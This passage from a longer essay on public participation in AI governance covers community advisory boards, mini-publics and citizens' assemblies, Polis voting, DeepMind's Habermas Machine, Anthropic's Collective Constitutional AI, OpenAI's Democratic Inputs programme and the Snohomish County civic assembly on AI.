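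Ullstein and colleagues also found 29 passages in the duties on high-risk systems where outsiders could supply knowledge that a company lacks. For instance, a provider has to judge which remaining risks are acceptable, and the people who would bear those risks could help. Legislators could make participation a duty within the existing procedures, without inventing new ones.

Washington State and Colorado have gone further for public agencies. Under their facial recognition laws, as Kaminski and Malgieri describe them, an agency must report on possible harm to marginalised communities, invite public comments and hold at least three community meetings. The agency must consider what people tell it, but can still decide against them.

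### Community boards and paid representatives

A standing board gives residents a more lasting role than a meeting about one system. Oakland, California, set up its Privacy Advisory Commission after residents protested a planned surveillance system with cameras in schools and public housing. At least six of its nine members must live in the city. The commission has examined police use of facial recognition, number-plate readers and devices that track mobile phones.

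In Seattle, city departments need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. A seven-person working group first assesses how the technology would affect privacy and civil liberties. At least five members must represent organisations that serve communities with a history of heavy surveillance, such as immigrants and religious minorities. The council still makes the binding decision. Most boards of this kind only advise, and many lack money. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a national study of police advisory boards that cast doubt on the usefulness of many of them.

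Governments could also appoint affected people as advisers to the agencies that buy and regulate AI. Anna Lenhart proposes this in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026), using drug regulation as her model. During the AIDS epidemic, patients pressed the FDA to consider their experience. The agency now has a few hundred patient representatives, whom it recruits and trains to advise on matters such as the design of clinical trials, the outcomes to measure and the wording of labels. The FDA screens them for conflicts of interest before they start work as special government employees, a status for temporary advisers.

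Lenhart would create a similar role for "decision subjects", the people about whom an AI system helps to decide, such as job applicants or families seeking a housing voucher. They could, for example, help to choose the measure of fairness for a fraud detection system. Her plan has three parts:

1. The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, would consult decision subjects when it assesses the risks of a system, tests it before purchase and monitors it afterwards.
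2. NIST would involve them in drafting standards for particular uses, such as AI in hiring or education.
3. Congress would let any new AI regulator appoint them. 

Job centres, libraries and community groups would help find representatives, who would receive training in the agency's procedures and in discussing issues with experts on equal terms.

This proposal scales fairly well. A few representatives can influence a purchase for many offices or a standard for a whole industry, and suppliers may also apply the government's requirements to their commercial products. But the proposal gives representatives little power. Under the draft legal text, the agency would "solicit the views of decision subjects", so it could hear their objections and still buy the system.

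### Legal ways to give participants more power

Kaminski and Malgieri know of no law that makes a company or agency adopt the recommendations of the people it consults. They suggest several ways to strengthen the rules. Legislators could make consultation mandatory, which should be easiest where they regulate public bodies. They could require a company to explain why it consulted nobody, as a November 2024 draft of Californian rules proposed, or to report each time it goes ahead with something participants opposed. If enough people objected, a regulator could examine the system more closely, or even ban or recall it. The strongest measure would give affected people a veto.

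Even a duty to report objections would make a difference, because they can otherwise go unnoticed. Kaminski and Malgieri give an example under Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024. A company assesses the risks of its system and consults a community, as NIST's voluntary framework suggests. The community objects, and the company goes ahead. Because following the framework gives the company a defence against the state's attorney general, neither the attorney general nor the legislature may ever hear about the objection.

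Participants also need money, information and independent experts. Kaminski and Malgieri have found no law that explicitly funds these for affected groups. They favour public funding, partly because people paid by a company may find it hard to oppose it. The money could come from fines on large technology companies or a tax on companies whose products endanger fundamental rights. They turn to the legal scholar Michele Gilman for practical methods. She draws on environmental protection, poverty policy and land use, where official guidance already covers how to publicise a meeting and help people attend.

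Kaminski and Malgieri concede that strict rules could overwhelm small companies and well-funded groups could capture the process at the expense of more vulnerable people. They would strengthen the duties at least for higher-risk systems. That seems sensible, since a veto over every minor purchase would use up the time people need for the decisions that matter most to them.

### The objection from scale

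All of these procedures take time from the same people. Under the AI Act alone, a disability organisation might want to influence the European Commission's advisory forum, the standards bodies, its national regulators and every company that assesses a relevant system. Kaminski and Malgieri worry about "participation fatigue", and want affected people to have more influence over general policy so they don't have to repeat themselves for each system. This would save a lot of work, but a clinic still couldn't learn from a general policy on AI scribes whether its own patients want one.

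Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, trace the difficulty to three tensions between commercial AI and community participation. The first is between centralised and distributed development. A company can update an AI scribe for all its customers at once, whereas a participatory project spreads the work and decisions across many places.

Publics also differ in who defines them. A company can define a calculable public from its data, such as all users over 70 in a region. The members of a self-identified public, such as deaf patients who form an organisation, decide who belongs to it. The company could survey thousands of people from its data without reaching anyone those patients would accept as a spokesperson.

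The last disagreement is between instrumental and intrinsic views of public input, and it resembles the way Delgado and colleagues divide motives. A company that values public input only as a means to an end has reason to stop once further interviews bring no improvement, even if many affected people have had no say.

Young and colleagues consider these tensions "contingent", meaning that they depend on how people organise the work, which they could do differently. Companies invested heavily to make AI work across many settings, and participation would need similar investment in its own infrastructure. Meg Young adds in Tech Policy Press that affected people can direct developers towards problems that exist in practice. Investment would help with costs that many projects share, such as training, translation and recruitment, but would do less to reduce the hours each participant spends on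 each decision.

Others question whether participation has to scale. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, reviewed an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to design procedures for public participation in generative AI. They found that the teams shared several assumptions they rarely stated, including that participation must be scalable and must concern a single model. Dropping the second assumption makes the task easier because communities with different needs no longer have to agree, but a hospital considering twenty systems still has to decide on each one.

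### The participatory ceiling

Foundation models are the hardest case for community power, because their developers intend them for almost everyone. Suresh and colleagues reviewed how developers had involved outsiders in these models. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Other developers have asked members of the public to vote on principles for a model, or have paid outside experts to find its weaknesses. In nearly every case the developer decided how to use the input, and participants had no say in whether to build or release the model.

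Suresh and colleagues conclude that there is a participatory ceiling and give two causes, one of which is corporate control. A few companies own the data and computing power and answer to shareholders. Because these companies deny liability for what customers do with their models, they gain little from working with the people those customers might harm. Partnering with an advocacy group could also expose them to public criticism and regulation.

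The other cause is that developers aim to build universal models. Participation works best when people discuss something they know. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher asked whether respect or clarity is the more important value for a language model. She could contribute far more to a discussion about using an AI tutor in her own classroom. A universal model also affects so many groups that each has to compete with all the others for one developer's attention.

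These causes call for different remedies. If a government took over a leading AI company, the company would no longer answer to private shareholders, but it would still make one model for hospitals, schools and banks in many countries. Suresh and colleagues accept that the problem also arises when a university, a government or an open-source community runs the project. If a private company made a model only for transcribing consultations in one city, patients could discuss it in concrete terms, but the company could still ignore them.

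Universality makes it hard to give each affected group real power. If 1,000 groups have equal votes on releasing a model, each has a thousandth of the votes. Giving every group a veto would make each one powerful, but if each has a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none objects is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten groups, the chance is about 90%. Systems with a narrower purpose affect fewer groups, so vetoes can give each group real power without blocking almost every system.

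The review is better evidence that the ceiling exists than that these are its causes. Suresh and colleagues chose relevant examples instead of sampling at random, and most of the models were both corporate and universal, so the examples cannot show how much each cause contributed.

### Three layers, and a place to refuse

Suresh and colleagues respond to the ceiling by moving most participation elsewhere. Their design has three layers, named after the parts of a floor.

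The foundation layer is the general-purpose model. Its developer would keep seeking public input and would also have to respond to demands from the layers above, for instance by paying writers for using their work.

The domain layer, called the "subfloor", serves a whole field such as clinical care or journalism. It could include adapted models, shared data, audits, standards and ways to seek redress. Nonprofits, local governments, advocacy organisations or unions would own it, which is meant to loosen corporate control. Participants would also have a more concrete task than deciding what is good for humanity. For example, they could require that a model not repeat known biases in how clinicians assess pain.

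The local layer, or "surface", is a particular use in a particular place. Patients and staff at a clinic would decide whether to allow the tool there. If they accepted it, they could add their own requirements, such as correct answers to the questions patients ask most often.

A medical AI scribe has to understand many accents and dialects without losing medical accuracy or repeating stereotypes. The developer of a general model knows too little about local speech and medical history to ensure this. A single clinic knows its patients, but it may have too few recordings of a less common dialect to test the scribe properly. If each clinic tested its own scribe, many would also repeat the same work.

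In the design, patient organisations would pool recordings from their communities. One in a mostly Black community might record African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. It might name Black maternal health as a major risk, and ask Black midwives what to record and which errors to look for. Another might record the accents and idioms of an Asian American immigrant community and name risks in mental health care. Together they would adapt one speech model to work for both communities and audit it for both sets of risks. The table shows how the work is divided.

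| Task | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Build the general model | Developer | Once per model |
| Collect speech from different communities | Patient organisations | Once for the domain, with additions as communities join |
| Adapt a shared speech model | Domain body | Once for all clinics, and again after a major change |
| Identify risks and write guidelines | Patient organisations, midwives, legal and medical experts | Once for the domain, with revisions |
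| Audit the shared model | Domain body | Regularly, for all clinics together |
| Decide whether to use the scribe | Patients and staff | At every clinic |
| Test it with local patients and procedures | Clinic | At every clinic that accepts it |
| Check the summary or opt out | Clinician and patient | At every appointment |

Let D be the number of days the shared work takes, L the number of days one local decision takes, and *n* the number of hospitals. If every hospital does everything, each spends D + L days. With a domain layer, each spends D/*n* + L. Suppose the shared work takes 1,000 days, a local decision takes 20, and there are 215 hospital trusts, as in England. The work per trust falls from 1,020 days to about 25.

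The design makes technical checks scalable, but the right to refuse still takes time in each place. However many trusts join, each one needs at least 20 days for its local decision, and another 20 for every update that needs a fresh decision. A trust could reduce that time by reconsidering only the updates that add a new function or lead to a new use.

### Evidence for the design

The clinical case and two others, on journalism and financial services, are hypothetical. Suresh and colleagues based them on current uses of AI, real organisations and conversations with an expert in each field. They offer the cases as starting points for practical tests. No trial of the complete design was known as of December 2026.

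Some projects resemble parts of it. The founders of the patient panel at Stanford Health Care recruited 14 patients, according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026). The panel does work that belongs to the local layer, but it only makes recommendations.

The domain layer has fewer precedents. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), an atlas of participatory AI projects, lists 39 community-led projects but only three with co-governance, in which communities and institutions share control. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects, but took part in model training in only 16 and in model development in only nine. Patient organisations that wanted to adapt and maintain a speech model would therefore have few examples to follow.

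*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) tests systems made of components from many contributors. A community could supply a component for its own dialect without training a whole model. But the researchers assembled and ran the systems themselves, and state that their work does not include collective governance. They suggest that later projects could give more weight in decisions to contributors whose components add more to the result. This would suit groups that supply data or software, but a patient who supplies neither would have no vote and could still be harmed by an error.

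### Who controls the domain layer

The domain layer could move the argument about who decides from the AI company to a new organisation. Someone has to define the domain and choose its members. An organisation of pregnant migrants might belong under maternity care, migrant health or clinical care in general, and would have a different amount of influence in each. Suresh and colleagues leave open how to draw these boundaries, but warn that a domain body with a very wide remit, such as the whole English language, would centralise power again.

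In Suresh and colleagues' financial example, the industry could easily keep control. Banks are exploring language models to detect fraud, and may wrongly decline payments from some groups more often than others. The researchers suggest spot checks, a public hotline and working groups of advocates and people with direct experience. But they would attach the working groups to a body such as the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which issues guidance to financial companies. The companies' own lawyers and risk managers would then decide how to apply the findings, so cardholders could warn early about a faulty system but could not stop it.

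A domain body also depends on the developer of the foundation model. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) points out that consent to training does not settle who may change, sell or withdraw the model. Patient organisations might therefore agree to the use of their recordings and then lose control of the resulting speech model. A licence on the data helps only if someone enforces it, so *Terms of Care* (2026), on data about disability communities, proposes records of who uses the data and intermediaries who can help to enforce the conditions. Similarly, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who pool computing power to train a model have no control over it if someone else then closes it off.

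Suresh and colleagues' best answer to this is collective bargaining. In their journalism case, one writer has little chance of making an AI company pay for training data, but a union such as the NewsGuild could assemble a large collection of articles and negotiate a licence for all its members. Patient organisations could do the same with recordings of dialects missing from the developer's data. But bargaining works only for groups that have something the developer needs. Benefit claimants, for example, have little to withhold from the supplier of a fraud detection system, so they would need a legal veto or an ally in government.

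Responsibility for mistakes is another open problem. If a scribe omits a drug allergy, the developer can blame the adapted speech model, the domain body can blame the general model, and both can blame the hospital for failing to check the summary. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that their layers spread accountability in this way and that scholars have not resolved how to assign it. A contract between the three could assign it in advance, but a patient organisation may be unable to afford the liability insurance.

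The domain layer makes it easier to settle who decides, because it replaces an almost unlimited public with patients, clinicians and organisations that can identify one another and discuss a specific risk. *The Right to AI* (2025) favours a similar mix of local autonomy and standard guidelines, but warns that bureaucracy and the pursuit of profit can weaken communities' decisions.

Communities also need to be able to refuse a system in practice. Large suppliers of electronic patient records, such as Epic, increasingly build AI scribes into their software. A clinic can turn down a scribe sold separately, but it can hardly give up its records software to avoid a built-in one. Its patients' decision to refuse a built-in scribe can therefore take effect only if the supplier lets the clinic switch it off.

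## The case for deliberation by small representative groups

Most people will never have time to study the AI systems that affect them. Supporters of mini-publics therefore want a few dozen or a few hundred people to study one question properly on everyone's behalf. A mini-public is rather like a jury that considers a policy instead of a court case.

McKinney and Chwalisz (2025), writing for the nonprofit DemocracyNext, stress that independent facilitators structure the discussion and that members must give reasons for their views and listen to one another. This takes far longer than a survey, but a survey cannot replace it. For example, a hospital can learn little from the even split in Healthwatch's poll about the conditions under which opponents would accept an AI scribe. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that, for AI regulation in general, polls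 give only broad indications of how the public would judge particular proposals.

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, makes the most ambitious case. In the podcast *Public Participation in AI Governance With Hélène Landemore* (2026), she argues that elected officials, technical experts and AI companies should not decide AI's purpose and limits by themselves. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), she proposes an assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. She thinks it could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI.

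Her earlier book, *Democratic Reason* (2013), gives a reason to trust such a group. She argued that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of cleverer people who think alike, because its members notice different things. Choosing members by lottery is an easy way to get this variety. The argument applies best to questions that people can answer partly from their own experience, such as how much privacy to give up for a shorter wait. Forty varied amateurs still know less than one security researcher about whether a model can break into computer networks, so they have to hear from the researcher before judging how much risk is acceptable.

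Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, who has organised hundreds of such events, reports that deliberation leaves people better informed and better able to weigh competing aims. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) describes two forums her lab ran with Meta, in which 1,500 people from six countries discussed AI chatbots and agents. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. They were open to many uses of chatbots as long as companies informed people properly. Siu's lab works with the companies whose products the public discusses, but she says voluntary experiments are not enough.

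Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, is the best-known advocate of combining lotteries with software. In 2024 her ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to invite people to an online assembly about scam advertisements, including ones made with AI. About 450 people took part in small video groups.

### Selection by lot with quotas

An open meeting attracts people who have a free evening and strong feelings. Jillian Youngblood runs Civic Genius, an American organisation that sets up civic assemblies, as Americans often call mini-publics. In The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), an editorial in a local newspaper in Washington State, she describes the usual audience as "professional citizens", angry people and people with a personal interest. A lottery with quotas reduces this problem in four steps:

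1. The organiser sends invitations to a large random sample of households.
2. People who are willing to serve reply and give details such as their age, sex, education and neighbourhood.
3. The organiser sets quotas from census figures. If 30% of adults are over 60, for example, a panel of 40 has 12 seats for them.
4. Software finds panels that satisfy all the quotas at once, and a lottery picks one of them.

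The quotas are necessary because some groups are more willing to serve than others. Suppose half the adults in a county have a degree, but 300 of the 400 volunteers do. A simple lottery for 40 seats would on average seat 30 graduates and 10 others. Reserving 20 seats for each group makes the panel more representative of the county, but it gives a graduate who volunteers a 1 in 15 chance of selection and a non-graduate who volunteers a 1 in 5 chance.

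With many quotas, someone with an unusual combination of traits might fit into hardly any valid panel. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a method to limit this unfairness. The software assigns a probability to each of many valid panels so that the volunteer least likely to be selected has as high a chance as the quotas allow. It then raises the next-lowest chance in the same way, and so on.

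Quotas can correct only for what the organiser measures. Non-graduates who answer a letter about AI may care more about AI than those who ignore it. Some organisers therefore also set quotas for opinions on the topic. Many pay participants, so that people who could not otherwise give up a weekend can come.

### Why others should accept the result

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that even if members of a mini-public resemble other citizens at the start, they no longer think like them after hearing weeks of evidence. Deliberation is meant to change how members think, so other citizens cannot assume that the group decided as they would have. If its decision is binding, they must obey it without having gone through the same reasoning.

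Supporters can reply that people already defer to juries and regulators without hearing the evidence themselves. Members of a mini-public also don't have to win elections or please donors. But a jury decides one case under a law that a legislature passed, whereas an assembly on AI might write the rules for everyone.

Most organisers avoid the problem by letting the mini-public advise while elected officials decide. This answers Lafont's objection, since voters can still remove the officials, but the officials can ignore the advice. A government could make that harder by promising in advance to answer each recommendation with reasons, or by putting the main ones to a referendum. Either would also let other citizens judge the mini-public's arguments for themselves.

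### Polis-style voting

A room holds only so many people, so advocates use software to include others. The best-known program is Polis, which vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic project, used in 2015 to find common ground on the regulation of Uber. It works as follows:

1. Participants write short statements about a topic.
2. Other participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement. They cannot reply to it, which makes it harder to start a quarrel.
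3. The software turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
4. It uses the numbers to place people on a map, with those who vote alike close together, and divides the map into opinion groups.
5. It looks for statements that every group supports.

Suppose 100 patients vote on three statements about an AI scribe. A typical enthusiast wants the scribe in every clinic, wants the hospital to delete recordings quickly, and opposes a ban in mental health clinics, so her row of votes is (1, 1, −1). A typical sceptic's row is (−1, 1, 1). They differ on the first and third statements, so the software puts them in separate groups. It scores each statement by multiplying the share who agree in one group by the share who agree in the other.

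| Statement | Group A (80 people) | Group B (20 people) | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the scribe in every clinic | 90% agree | 10% agree | 74% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Delete recordings within a week | 80% agree | 90% agree | 82% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Never use the scribe in mental health clinics | 20% agree | 95% agree | 35% | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |

A simple majority vote would put the scribe in every clinic. The score prevents this, because a large group cannot make up for the opposition of a small one. Only the rule on deleting recordings is common ground. Polis itself adjusts the shares slightly so that a group with very few votes does not distort the result.

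But the method treats the third statement the same way. Nearly everyone in group B wants to keep the scribe out of mental health clinics. If many of them are patients there, they have the most at stake, but their demand scores poorly because others do not share it. The software also leaves open whether to use the scribe at all, which is the decision the hospital has to make.

McKinney and Chwalisz do not count using Polis alone as deliberation, because participants only write statements and vote. They call this closer to opinion mapping, and suggest using Polis to set a mini-public's agenda or to bring in views from people who are not members.

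### AI mediation and the Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to automate a different part of the work, the search for a statement that a whole group can accept. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free discussion among equals. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works in rounds:

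1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to choose the winner.
4. Members read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements and chooses again.

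The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one comparison, a member of each group acted as mediator and also wrote statements for it. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' opinions tended to move closer together. The revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms as well as to the majority's view. The researchers found similar results in an online assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

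A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not trained facilitators. Still, the system could serve thousands of groups at once, which no team of human facilitators could do.

McKinney and Chwalisz also note that such methods arguably stretch the meaning of deliberation because people do not deal with one another directly. The system does not check facts either, so a group could settle on a statement that a scribe is safe as long as a doctor checks its notes, without anybody finding out how often doctors miss the errors. In a mini-public, an expert witness could present that evidence, and members could question her about it before drafting anything.

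### AI-guided comments on proposed rules

Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins, proposes using AI to improve a much older form of participation. American agencies must publish most proposed rules, accept written comments from anyone, and respond to significant objections. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives an example of how slow and burdensome this process can be. The Environmental Protection Agency needed three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. It received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Most comments on major rules are copies of form letters, and agencies concentrate on those from well-resourced parties who might sue. Many of the people a rule affects never hear of it.

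His proposal has three layers. To see how they might work, suppose an agency proposes a rule on AI systems that help decide disability benefit claims.

- **Explanation.** The agency publishes a plain-language account of the rule and a chatbot that answers questions about it, with links to the official documents. A claimant could ask whether the rule covers her own case. The chatbot's answers would have no legal force.
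- **Guided comments.** The system asks her how the rule affects her, what she disputes, what evidence she has and what she would prefer. It helps her connect her complaint to the relevant part of the proposal, in terms that the agency has to address. If she has no relevant objection, it helps her see that too.
- **Grouping.** The agency uses AI to sort all the comments by issue and answers each group of objections. It counts identical letters as a sign of public concern, but does not treat each as separate evidence, and it discloses the weights it uses.

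Caputo thinks agencies could build the first layer with existing technology and calls the second more ambitious. He also worries that a structured form might force unusual concerns into the agency's prepared categories, so he would keep free-text comments for people who want them.

The agency would control the chatbot, and could design it to stress a rule's benefits and play down its drawbacks. Caputo would require the chatbot to present credible alternatives and the best arguments for them, have an outside body check samples of its answers, and let people sue over biased ones. Companies could flood the process with invented comments, so he would verify that each comment comes from a real person. He accepts that richer parties could buy better AI to write their comments, but expects ordinary people to gain more because they start with so little. Agencies could also become dependent on their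 software supplier, so he wants them to be able to audit the software and switch suppliers.

Guided comments would let anyone take part without being picked by lottery. But commenters would never meet, and nothing would ensure that they were representative. The agency would also still make the decision, so the process would be consultation. Caputo himself argues that AI should not settle disputes about values, such as how to weigh drug safety against patients' access to a drug, and should only clarify the choice for the people who settle them.

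### Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI

AI companies have tried several of these methods on their own models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 people to help write a chatbot's constitution, which is a list of principles used to train it. An AI model picks the answers that better fit the principles, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers like those. Until then, Anthropic's staff had written the list.

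The participants were a roughly representative sample of American adults. Using Polis, they contributed 1,127 statements about how the chatbot should behave and cast more than 38,000 votes. They averaged fewer than 40 votes each, a small fraction of the statements. The software found two opinion groups. Anthropic kept statements that had high agreement in both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles for training. The resulting list shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own list.

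It left out the contested statements. One was that AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty and personal responsibility before collective welfare. The two groups disagreed about both.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The first model showed less bias on tests covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, and the two performed about equally in language and mathematics.

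Dropping contested principles is fair in one sense, because neither group can impose its view. But a chatbot still has to answer when a user asks about liberty and the common good. If the constitution gives no guidance, the answer depends on the training data and on choices that the company's staff made elsewhere. The method thus gives the public the most influence where people already agree, even though contested questions most need someone with the authority to decide them.

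### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme

The OpenAI programme on public participation that Moats and Ganguly reviewed also began in 2023. Each of the ten teams received $100,000 and had to run an experiment with at least 500 people. OpenAI preferred online methods that could scale, and nearly all the teams produced variations on Polis. The researchers read the teams' reports, interviewed or emailed members of six teams, and identified six shared assumptions. Some teams had already departed from at least one of these, as the table shows.

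| Assumption | Criticism | What one of the teams did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Participation must scale | It need not involve a choice between large numbers and close attention to people | Common Ground held video calls of three or four people, with a chatbot as facilitator |
| It concerns one general model | People could help build smaller models for specific uses | Ubuntu-AI worked with African artists on an image generator designed to credit and pay them |
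| One procedure suits everyone | Every procedure favours some kinds of people | Inclusive AI tested different voting methods with disabled Americans and people from the Global South |
| The output is a list of principles | Principles conflict, and do not say how to apply them | Case Law for AI asked people to judge answers to particular situations |
| The aim is consensus | Agreement can hide real differences | Recursive Public mapped the range of opinion as a starting point for discussion |
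| Participants must be a representative sample | Small groups remain a minority in any such sample | Inclusive AI deliberately recruited groups that usually have little influence |

The criticism of principles applies especially to approval. One case in the Case Law project concerned a user whose guest refused to leave his apartment. The right answer depends on details such as the state he lives in and whether the guest has hit him, and a principle such as "be helpful" doesn't determine how those details should affect the answer. Carl Miller of the Recursive Public team told Moats and Ganguly that values were a good starting point for discussion but a poor basis for policy. Judging cases avoids the vagueness of principles but takes more work, because each change in the details makes a new case.

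Ron Eglash, who oversaw Ubuntu-AI, sees agreement and diversity as two ends of a range and thinks a good procedure balances them. He suggests that many different local discussions could feed into more central ones. The Common Ground team agreed that existing communities could use its method, but warned against handing the whole decision to the public, who cannot be expert in both AI and government.

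Moats and Ganguly also tried an open-ended discussion themselves, with a small group of teachers in Kolkata who asked ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples, such as a sentence about a fox, but the teachers did not mind the fox. One worried instead that pupils would learn to predict the questions if teachers across the country used the same tool. The group was too small and informal to prove much, but it illustrates how organisers can miss a problem by choosing the topic in advance.

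OpenAI did not have to act on the results of any of the ten experiments. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who called such exercises "market research" if nothing is at stake. The teams told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI had not tried to steer the work, but many also had the impression that the company was not very interested in the results. OpenAI did later collect public views on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

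### The Snohomish County assembly

A more recent assembly dealt with a government's own use of AI. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents, and its council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to hold a civic assembly. Local journalists had obtained thousands of pages of chat logs from the city of Everett, which showed officials using ChatGPT for many tasks. *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that this coverage led the organisers to make AI the subject. The Herald also reported that a worker in nearby Bellingham had told an AI tool to steer its answers away from one software supplier. The city gave a rival the $2.7 million contract, although the losing bid was $1 million cheaper.

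Civic Genius mailed invitations to residents and chose members by a lottery balanced by sex, race, area and other characteristics. The members included a retired engineer, a social worker, a trainee police officer and a middle-school teacher. Over three weekends in May and June 2026, they agreed on shared values, heard from experts in law, technology and government, and drafted recommendations in small groups.

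Accounts of the assembly's size differ. *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, by National Civic League, the organisation to which Civic Genius belongs, reports that 40 residents began. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also refers to 40 people, and to more than 1,000 hours of collective work. Sanford, who interviewed members, counted 29. Some members may have dropped out. National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like* puts the work at roughly 40 hours. If each member worked that long, the total would be about 1,160 hours for 29 people and 1,600 for 40, so New America's figure fits 29 better.

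A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. With 29 members voting, 24 had to be in favour, so any six could block a proposal. This high threshold favours common ground, much like the scores in Polis, but here the members had argued with one another before they voted. Among other things, they recommended that the county:

- keep humans as the final decision-makers
- tell residents whenever they are dealing with AI, including in replies to emails
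- publish a plan for keeping data safe, and give residents legal recourse if their data leaks
- set up a "human oversight board" of technical experts, community members and county employees.

They also called for more transparency and regular audits as the county signs more contracts for AI. They found it harder to agree on whether the county could replace its employees with AI.

Each member received $500, or about $12.50 an hour, which is below the state's minimum wage. These payments total $14,500 for 29 members or $20,000 for 40. The full cost was higher because the assembly also had eight facilitators, mailed invitations and an independent evaluation.

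The assembly presented its final report to the council on 8 July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. The council recognised the assembly's work that month (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Before the assembly met, the organisers expected the council to say which proposals it would carry out, and why. Council member Jared Mead told Sanford that the council probably could not adopt them all, but that he hoped to pass as many as possible and would be disappointed if the council merely filed them away. As of December 2026, the council was not known to have voted to adopt any of the proposals.

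The members could write any recommendations they liked, but only in answer to the organisers' question of how the county should use AI. Jessica Rhodes, a member, complained that facilitators brought the discussion back to this question whenever someone raised the environmental effects of AI. Youngblood replied that the assembly had to stay focused on what the council wanted to know. Another member, Hillary Moralez, arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" and realised that this was not an option. She also said that the process had helped her understand how others think about AI and use it. But if members cannot recommend that the county do without AI, they lack the power to refuse, which supporters of community decisions consider essential.

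### Rules for many systems

A mini-public is scalable because the assembly's recommendations apply to every AI tool the county uses or might buy. The 1,160 hours do not increase with the number of tools, so they come to 116 hours per tool if the county has ten tools and fewer than 12 if it has 100.

Assemblies would take far more time if they had to examine each tool. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, according to Caputo, and classed 445 of them as high-impact. At 1,160 hours each, assemblies on the high-impact uses alone would take more than 500,000 hours of residents' time. Assemblies on other subjects can take as long. Culver City (2026), in California, reported that 60 residents had spent more than 1,500 hours on a single question about its budget process. Convening 12 people for one day would take only about 100 hours, but 12 people represent a county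 less well than 29, and after one day they would know little about the tool beyond what its supplier had told them.

A rule saves more work when it is precise. An official can quickly check whether a chatbot tells residents that it is a chatbot. Checking that humans remain the final decision-makers is much harder. A clerk who has two minutes to approve each suggestion from an AI system formally makes the final decision, but may in practice accept whatever the system proposes. Someone has to watch how the clerk works and judge whether the clerk is really making the decisions. An assembly could make the rule more precise, for example by requiring a minimum time for each decision, but it cannot foresee every tool, and a precise rule may soon be out of date.

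The Snohomish members seem to have recognised this, since they proposed a permanent board to advise on future issues. The board could review individual tools between assemblies. Its independence would depend on how the county chose the community members. If officials picked them, and county employees and experts could outvote them, the board would resemble the committees that Arnstein called placation. Choosing them by lottery for fixed terms would make the board more like the assembly.

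McKinney and Chwalisz distinguish five kinds of scale. Organisers can put more people into one process ("scaling out"), take it to international institutions ("up"), hold more processes ("across"), give them more influence over decisions ("deep"), or improve the quality of discussion ("in"). Polis and AI facilitators mostly help with scaling out. DemocracyNext plans an AI assistant to help organisers prepare documents such as invitations, which would make it easier to hold more assemblies. But McKinney and Chwalisz doubt that AI can do much to increase assemblies' influence, because that depends on persuading officials, often from rival parties, to share power.

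The *Citizens' Track on AI* campaign calls for global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance, and for local decisions about AI to take account of everyone they affect. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign published a white paper around the time of meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and sent recommendations for the next United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

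A local assembly could recommend what a town should require of any AI system it buys. A global assembly, like the one Landemore proposes, could recommend the conditions under which companies should be free to release powerful models. In both cases, someone else would have to test whether a particular system met the conditions, and would need the authority to stop it if it did not.

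## The case for approving by default and reviewing on challenge

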